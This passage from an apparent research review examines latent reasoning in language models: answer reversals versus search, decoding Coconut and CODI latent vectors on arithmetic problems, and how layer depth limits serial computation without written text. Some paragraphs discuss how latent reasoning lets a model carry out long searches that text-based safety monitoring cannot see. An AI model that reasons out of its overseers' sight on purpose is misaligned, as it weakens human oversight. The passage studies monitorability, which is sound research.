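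They count a reversal when one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps and a different answer, which is also the final one, later leads for at least three. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. On a question about classifying starfish, for example, "fish" led first, followed by "echinoderm", the correct answer.

The abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question in 72% of reversals, the next most similar in 22%, and the least similar in 6%. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%. A third is a fairer baseline because these shares cover only the three wrong options, but 72% is still far above it.

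They also report that accuracy was 34% higher where a reversal occurred. The new answer, which is also the final one, was correct in only 52% of reversals. If the 34% is a relative increase, accuracy in the other cases was about 39%. The cases with and without reversals are different, so the comparison does not show that changing the answer caused the higher accuracy.

Cui and Ye call the process search, citing as evidence that the model's preferences took longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible and that it stayed undecided when no option was correct. But a model that only weighs evidence for four given answers could behave the same way. A quick association between "starfish" and "fish" might dominate at first, until slower recall of the biology outweighs it. The leading answer would then change without the model exploring a branch, finding a contradiction or restoring an earlier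 state.

"Revision" therefore describes these results better than "backtracking". An experimenter could test for something closer to search by suppressing the new answer just after a reversal. If the model had ruled out "fish", it should switch to another option. If it was only comparing strengths of evidence, it might well return to "fish". There is a stronger case for calling Zhu and colleagues' construction a search, because each vector extends the set of explored nodes, although that search never backtracks.

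### Decoding latent steps

Latent reasoning can be readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested Coconut and CODI on arithmetic word problems, where the models need at least some of their latent vectors. For each vector, they listed the ten closest tokens in the model's vocabulary.

In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Three of the vectors are closest to the tokens 30, 40 and 70, which are the minutes she spends on crosswords, on sudokus and in total.

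The researchers then searched these lists for complete known solutions. They found one in 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24–36% of incorrectly answered ones. They found solutions taken from unrelated problems in only 2–8%. In these searches, a step could also use numbers from the question. When it could not, three of the four models had a complete solution in only 8–17% of their correct answers, because their vectors contained mostly results.

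Another method, which needs no known solution, proposes a calculation for each vector, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes as the calculation predicts. For Coconut based on GPT-2, this produced a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the model uses the calculations they decode. The models were also trained on written solutions, which may have made their vectors easier to read. The problems involve short calculations with no false starts, so these results don't show whether anyone could decode a search with abandoned branches.

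### The limit set by the number of layers

A transformer can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps without writing text. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, at the same position or earlier ones, so a chain of computation moves up through the layers and ends at the top. The model's cache of earlier results does not extend the chain, because only layers above the one that produced a result can build on it. To continue, the model has to write a token, which it then reads back in at the bottom layer. This supports Korbak's view of the trace as working memory.

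The limit applies to the length of a chain of deductions, not to the number of options. In the puzzle, a network could test P = 2 and P = 3 in parallel, under both values of U. It would need enough layers for the longest chain, but not a separate layer for each of the eleven assignments. On graphs, merging sets can let a network find a path with far fewer layers than the path has steps. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* cites results that the number of layers needed to find connections grows only logarithmically. The number of options a network can track at once depends more on the size of its vectors.

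Latent reasoning weakens the limit considerably. Huginn has only eight different layers, but repeating four of them 30 times makes a single pass 124 layers deep. Coconut runs another full pass for each vector it feeds back into the model. Both designs can carry out longer serial searches without writing any text, so anyone monitoring a model for safety needs to know whether it reasons this way.

An ordinary transformer has a limited number of layers, so if a computation needs a longer chain of dependent steps than the layers allow, some intermediate results must pass through the text. Those results may not appear in plain words, and the text may omit options the model rejected between one token and the next. It is also hard to know how long a chain a problem requires, because a better method may shorten it, as counting does for X = 1.

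The limit can still rule out some explanations of an answer. Suppose a procedure needs 100,000 steps, each depending on the last, and an ordinary transformer with 100 layers writes two lines before answering. The transformer cannot have carried out that procedure, so it must have used a shorter method, recalled the answer or guessed.
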